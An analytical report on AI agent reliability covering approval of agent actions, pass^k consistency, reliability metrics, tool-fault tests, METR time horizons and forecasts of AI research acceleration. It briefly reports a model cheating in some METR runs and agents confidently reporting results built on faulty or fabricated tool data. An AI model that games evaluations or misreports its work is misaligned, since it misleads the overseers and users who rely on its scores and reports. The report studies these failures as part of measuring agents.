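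The August survey had only 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. They were VentureBeat readers and panel members who volunteered, and they were a separate group from the July respondents. More of them made the final decision on AI purchases than in July, but support also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Still, a one-month change between two small groups of volunteers is weak evidence about companies in general.

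The respondents had some reason for caution. Of those whose companies test agents before release, 61% said that at least once in the past year, an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

Human approval helps only if the person reads the requests, and hardly anyone can stay careful through hundreds of them. At 30 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take six hours to read, while the three that remain after automatic review would take a minute and a half. The better default is for a person to review only the requests that remain. The best argument for frequent approval is that a careful person knows things the automatic reviewer may not, such as which database keeps the business running. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

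People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of its individual requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, but the users had at least read them.

Because an automatic reviewer may miss one dangerous action in ten, the other safeguards have to limit the damage a missed action can do. For the invoicing program's move to a new database, the team could give the agent a copy of the data, a login that works only on that copy, and a sandbox with no connection to the live system. The agent could then work for hours without asking for permission. A programmer would approve the plan at the start and personally switch the program to the new database. The team would keep the old database for a month in case the new one was missing something.

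## Consistency across repeated runs

Suppose a company gives two agents the same ten tasks every month. Agent A has a 60% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds at the same six and always fails at the other four. Both average 60%, but B is far more useful. Once the company knows which four tasks B fails, it can give them to a person and rely on B for the rest, whereas any of A's results might be wrong.

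Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, can distinguish agents with the same average success rate. For a set of tasks, it is the average of p^k, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. Over eight attempts, agent A, which has a 60% success rate on every task, scores 0.6^8, or about 1.7%. Agent B, which always succeeds on six of its ten tasks and always fails the other four, scores 60%. Requiring a higher average, as METR does with its 80% time horizons, would not distinguish two such agents.

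Real models differ in the same way, though less starkly. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests how agents handle aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded about 59% of the time, but Qwen completed 37 of the 73 tasks in all three runs and Gemini completed 31. Even when a model's average stays the same between runs, its results on individual tasks can change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of computer use, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but about 48 tasks had a different result the second time.

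### From τ-bench to 20 runs per task

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent has to follow the company's written rules while it looks up records and changes orders or bookings, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites the result that made the metric popular: agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts could score as low as 25% when they had to succeed repeatedly.

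The best recent models do much better. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and had an estimated pass^20 of 46.9%. If it had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be only about 0.002%. It is therefore far more like agent B than agent A.

GPT-5.2 averaged 46.3%, but its pass^20 was only 11.8%. It solved 44 tasks in all 20 runs, failed 77 in all 20, and had mixed results on the other 386. (The 11.8% is higher than 44 out of 507 because the estimate gives some credit for tasks with only one or two failures.)

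Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. It could therefore suit a programmer with good tests, but Astra would be better for the accounts clerk.

### Do errors compound?

People often argue that agents can't be trusted with long tasks because small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

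The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. The invoice agent made two search mistakes but corrected both and delivered the right list. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors also has a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps correctly.

Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth because it has misunderstood the request. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 90% of its 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% it would complete if every step had an independent 1% chance of error.

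However, clustering can also hurt an agent, as when a wrong fact in its notes spoils many later steps. Other mistakes look like random slips. When models in *AeroCopilotBench* left out a required step and failed, they had usually performed that step in another run of the same task.

Nobody has a good general formula for how errors grow with task length, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open question. A company that wants to know how often an agent finishes a 100-step job should therefore run the whole job repeatedly instead of estimating the success rate of one step and multiplying it out.

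### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is reliable. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at one task, then:

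outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task with four successes in five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, so Agent B gets a perfect score. Agent A would score 0.04 over a very large number of runs, but would average about 0.23 with five runs per task, because chance often makes most of the five agree. Since an agent that always fails also gets a perfect score, the score means little without the success rate.

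Robustness is about changes that shouldn't matter, such as a tool that times out, a database that renames a field or a customer who words a request differently. For tool failures, the measure is:

fault robustness = success rate with faults / success rate without faults

Scores above 1 count as 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when some of its tools fail has a fault robustness of 0.9.

An agent is predictable if it can tell when it is likely to have failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They then sorted the tasks into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate:

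calibration = 1 − sum of (share of tasks in the group × |success rate − average confidence|)

Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and gets 70% of them right, and is 50% confident on another 40 and gets 45% right. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.86.

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

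Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules with how much harm the violations could do. The overall reliability score averages only the other three dimensions, because including safety in the average could hide a rare disaster.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The group left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

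The protocol called for five runs of each task. Further tests used reworded requests, reformatted data and tools that sometimes failed. The table gives τ-bench results from Princeton HAL, the group's website, for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
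| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists success rates from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 across both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability.

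That conclusion depends partly on how they built the score. Claude 3 Haiku failed five tasks out of six and still scored 0.69 out of 1, in part because it kept failing the same ones. That left the score little room to rise.

The table also lets us estimate pass^2. Since (2p − 1)² equals 4p² − 4p + 1, the average of p² is (outcome consistency + 4 × success rate − 1) / 4. This gives about 15% for Claude 3 Haiku, 55% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for GPT-5.5. Outcome consistency hardly changed, but many consistent failures became consistent successes, which is a big improvement for anyone who uses the agent repeatedly.

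The results on GAIA are less encouraging. GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 62.8% and a reliability of 0.79 in Princeton HAL's results. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Rewording a question also lowered several models' scores much more on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

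Calibration has improved on both benchmarks, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA, newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at identifying which of their answers are wrong, so a user who reviews only the low-confidence answers would still miss many mistakes.

The group used only one harness per benchmark, and with only 26 airline tasks, a couple of lucky results can noticeably change a score. An early version of the study used a faulty consistency formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results. The group corrected it after four readers reported the error, so the lower consistency figures from early 2026 are out of date. The corrected study doesn't cover any of the leading models of late 2026.

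### When tools fail

The near-perfect scores for fault robustness came from a mild test. It injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the test program itself then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. About one fault in ten would remain after the retries, so roughly 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent.

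Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used much harsher conditions, with many permanent faults. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. They tested two open models from OpenAI, and the one with six times as many parameters did not keep a larger share of its normal score. Some tasks may have been impossible with a tool permanently broken, so the 60% drop reflects the severity of the faults as well as the weakness of the agents.

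Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* varies the number of attempts, the wording of the request and the rate of tool failures together. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with normal wording, and 88.1% with reordered details, irrelevant information and corrections partway through the request. The correct result was the same in both cases, so the drop is a real weakness. The benchmark used only 20 tasks, two runs of each and two models that are now old, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

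Faults that produce no error message are probably the more serious problem. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents' tool calls, then replayed them with one of 12 kinds of fault, such as a value that was a week out of date. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. When the agents failed, they usually used the wrong data and reported the result with confidence, and they rarely crashed.

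An agent can be blamed for this only if it had some way to discover the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same bad outcome even though only one agent received information that contradicted the false data. If a stock tool reports six lamps when there are none, an agent with no other source can't detect the error. But if the order system shows the lamp as sold out, the agent should notice the conflict.

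### Which designs make agents more consistent

The best-supported way to make agents more consistent is to use a stronger model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents searched for the causes of software failures, with three runs per case. Replacing OpenAI's Luna model with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it cut the share solved in only one or two runs from 32–36% to 7–8%. The upgrade mostly made the agents succeed every time at cases they could already solve sometimes.

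*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in 467 tasks involving long chains of requests to other software. Every model solved 85% to 92% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share solved in all five ranged from 42% to 86%. For the leading models, the rate of solving a task in all five attempts (pass^5) was only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower than the rate for a single attempt (pass^1), while for GPT-5.4 mini it was 26.3 points lower.

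Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Their measure counts repeated failure as consistency, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

Retrying also works if there is a reliable way to tell good results from bad. With a perfect check and up to three attempts per task, agent A's success rate would rise from 60% to 93.6%, and its pass^8 from 1.7% to about 59%. Agent B would gain nothing, because it would fail the same four tasks again. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimization problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once in three runs but only seven every time. A good check could have more than doubled the number of tasks it completed dependably. Other failures recur. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never solved any task in all three attempts.

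Fuller instructions may help some models. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to work out what a circuit does by experimenting with its pins, then rebuild it. GPT-6 Astra passed five of 18 tasks in both runs without a description of the circuit's function, and seven with one. Claude Opus 5.5 passed six either way, and GPT-6 Astra's gain of two tasks could easily be chance.

Setting a model's temperature to zero is another popular measure, but it has less support. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks the next token. The Princeton group set it to zero for every model that allowed it, and results still varied, because tiny rounding differences on busy servers can change which token the model picks.

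In Gupta's tests, agents that reflected on their mistakes before trying again recovered from 67% of faults, while simpler agents recovered from 81%. With about 50 faults in each group, that gap may be due to chance, but *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also found that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable. It proposes a separate monitor that compares the agent's claims with what the tools returned.

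Fixed workflows keep the order of the steps from varying between runs, and critics can catch some bad runs. Both probably raise pass^k, but most studies of them report only average success rates. Training models directly for consistency might also help, but this is largely unproven. Calibration and safety have improved the most, so Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers already train for them.

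A company can measure consistency itself, but this takes more runs than most people expect. An agent with only a 55% chance of success will pass five runs in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty straight successes are good evidence that the true rate is above 86%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) warns that such evidence may no longer be valid once the model, prompt or tools change. The accounts clerk could keep a few old invoice folders with known answers, including the one with North Quay Print, and run the agent on each folder 20 times after every upgrade.

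## Task length and forecasts

Many forecasts about agents use METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

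success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half for any value of b.

METR estimated that a leading model in spring 2026 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 12 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours. If the success rate on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon, these two estimates determine b. At 1.5 hours, t / h is 1/8, and an 80% success rate requires (1/8)^b to equal 0.25, so b is 2/3. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 12 hours / 99^1.5, or about 44 seconds.

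This estimate of the 99% horizon depends on tiny differences in the data, so it is weak evidence that nobody should trust the agent with a one-minute job. The 99% horizon would be 11 seconds if the 80% horizon were one hour instead of 1.5, and almost two minutes if the 80% horizon were two hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If one task in 50 were broken, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

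The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

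The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

### A trend that outgrew its tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table shows its estimates for three overlapping periods. The last column shows what the horizon would be in early December 2026 if it grew at each rate from 12 hours in February.

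| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 35 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 60 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 127 hours |

The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set of tasks. The new set made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

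Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend under several assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to its better contractors, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

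Fithian's result suggests that some of the early growth was easy. Between GPT-4, with a horizon under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour, models crossed the whole range in which longer tasks are hardly more difficult. This effect can't explain the rise from one hour to about 12 over the following year.

By then METR was running out of long tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that model's horizon as at least 16 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

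The next measurement, of GPT-5.6 Sol, was less reliable because the model cheated in some runs. Excluding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. There is therefore good evidence that horizons on checkable software tasks kept growing through 2026, but no reliable figure in hours for the best current models.

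### Does length predict success?

On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), agents do no worse on projects that took freelancers longer. This is the main objection to using time horizons as a general measure of ability. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and the median RLI project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. If length determined success, METR's curve would predict that Opus 4.6 completes about half of such projects, but it completed 4.17% of RLI.

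A time horizon can't describe such results well, because the curve assumes that success falls as tasks get longer. Here, success depends more on whether the agent can see that a ring looks wrong than on whether the ring took two hours or 20.

RLI mixes very different kinds of work, which could hide an effect of length. If the short projects include a lot of music and the long ones a lot of simple digital art, length could matter within each kind but not show up in the overall results. The best agent in July had also completed only 38 of the 240 projects, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

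METR replies that it never claimed one horizon for all work. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. That answers the objection to the measurement, but forecasters still have no way to convert a 12-hour horizon on software work into a date for automated animation.

Another check comes from real work at OpenAI, which estimates how often its agents finish tasks that its researchers delegate to them without anyone stepping in. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It was lower on tasks of four to eight hours, where it rose from 13% to 35% (The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)).

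If three and six hours represent the task lengths in the two groups, METR's formula fits the October figures with a b of about 2/3 again and a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours. The March figures give a horizon of about 54 minutes, so it would have doubled roughly every five months. This is a crude calculation from two points per month, and researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. Still, it suggests that horizons are much shorter in real research than on METR's tasks but have been growing at a similar rate.

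*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from data released by OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's trend with Epoch's capabilities index gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. When he compares the same models, the horizon is still 33 times shorter than the extrapolation for OpenAI and 41 times shorter for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

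Naam addresses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because the data no longer exists. Such tasks could greatly distort the 80% horizon. If 18% of the delegated tasks were impossible, the agent would need to succeed at 97.6% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a b of 2/3, that would make its horizon look about 32 times too short. If only 10% were impossible, the factor would be less than three. The 50% horizon is less sensitive. Even with 18% impossible tasks, the true figure would be only about twice the 2.4 hours, so real research is still harder for agents than METR's tasks.

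Agents' success at OpenAI also depends on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve checking a training run but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

### Forecasts of wider automation

The forecasts of fastest progress assume that AI will speed up its own development. In November, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

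In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the assessment similarly and stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

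Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If the explanation is right, AI must also have sped up the work that people still led, unless Claude's share had grown a lot by October or something else contributed.

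OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time as agents take over others, and that computing power may also limit progress. Even so, the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's fast progress in mathematics.

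This forecast assumes that what happened in mathematics will happen in fields without proof checkers. AI research is a plausible next case, because many experiments measure whether a change helped. But the research also requires choosing which experiments to run, and models still have trouble with that kind of judgment. The assumption is even weaker for most other professions.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, which isn't directly comparable with Patel's 2030 because AI could match the best experts years before companies hand over all their work.

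The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. Consider forecasts of when agents will have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working month, or about 160 hours. If task length starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days, agents will reach that point in June 2027. If it starts at 2.4 hours in October, the figure from OpenAI's real work, and doubles every five months, they will reach it in spring 2029.

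### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI time horizons have grown faster than METR's estimate of a doubling every seven months. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon would have grown to a little over three hours in a year. A year later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above five.

Cotra was also too cautious. In January 2026, her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. By March, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and she guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. METR's tasks can't show whether her new guess is right.

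Other forecasts were too early. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. By then, GPT-5 had reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes, and models passed eight hours about six months later.

*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, overestimated the growth in task length and underestimated the speedup of AI research. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The figure was still only 1.5 hours the following spring. But Mowshowitz puts the speedup of AI research that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario.

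By its own measurements, OpenAI met the goal it set in autumn 2025 of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows a lot of human help. In the six months before OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

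### Which improvement will matter most

There is some direct evidence that better memory helps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in unfamiliar environments whose rules it had to work out. The model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with a harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. But this is one model on one benchmark, and discovering rules step by step depends unusually heavily on remembering earlier steps.

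Anthropic is betting on agents that learn after deployment, based on its tests with notes and dreaming. OpenAI emphasizes faster screen use and says GPT-6 Astra can do many everyday tasks faster than its users, but speed alone won't help with work the agent does badly.

Cotra argues that most year-long projects are really collections of shorter tasks. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might divide a project of any size among a team and keep records thorough enough that no single agent needs to understand the whole. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could itself be a two-month task. Epoch AI expects teams of agents to become more common because developers will train models to cooperate.

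*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues instead that verification is the bottleneck. This view has the strongest evidence, because agents have improved most on tasks where a program can score the result. Giving an agent a longer memory or a larger team would not enable it to tell whether an advertisement looks trustworthy.

### What agents cost

For many tasks, running an agent is already cheap. Latent Space says hiring someone for AI engineering work costs $200 to $1,000 a day, while having GPT-6 do it over two days costs about $100. On AutomationBench, the best model in late November cost about $3 for each task it fully completed.

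Agents that work through the screen have been far more expensive. Including failed attempts, Opus 4.8 cost about $350 for each OSWorld 2.0 task it fully completed, and these tasks typically take a skilled person less than two hours. Few companies would use an agent at that price, even if checking its work were free. Newer models are faster and more accurate, which should have lowered the cost per completed task considerably.

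Time horizons don't capture these differences. METR checks that each model had enough tokens, so a horizon measures what an agent can do with a generous budget, regardless of cost. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with a METR researcher, Filan (2026) asked whether progress comes from spending more to run the models. Some of it probably does, since agents that work for longer use more tokens. But cheaper models also keep catching up, as OpenAI's did on FrontierCode in November.

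Falling prices haven't reduced spending at OpenAI. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent answered a hypothetical question by saying they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.
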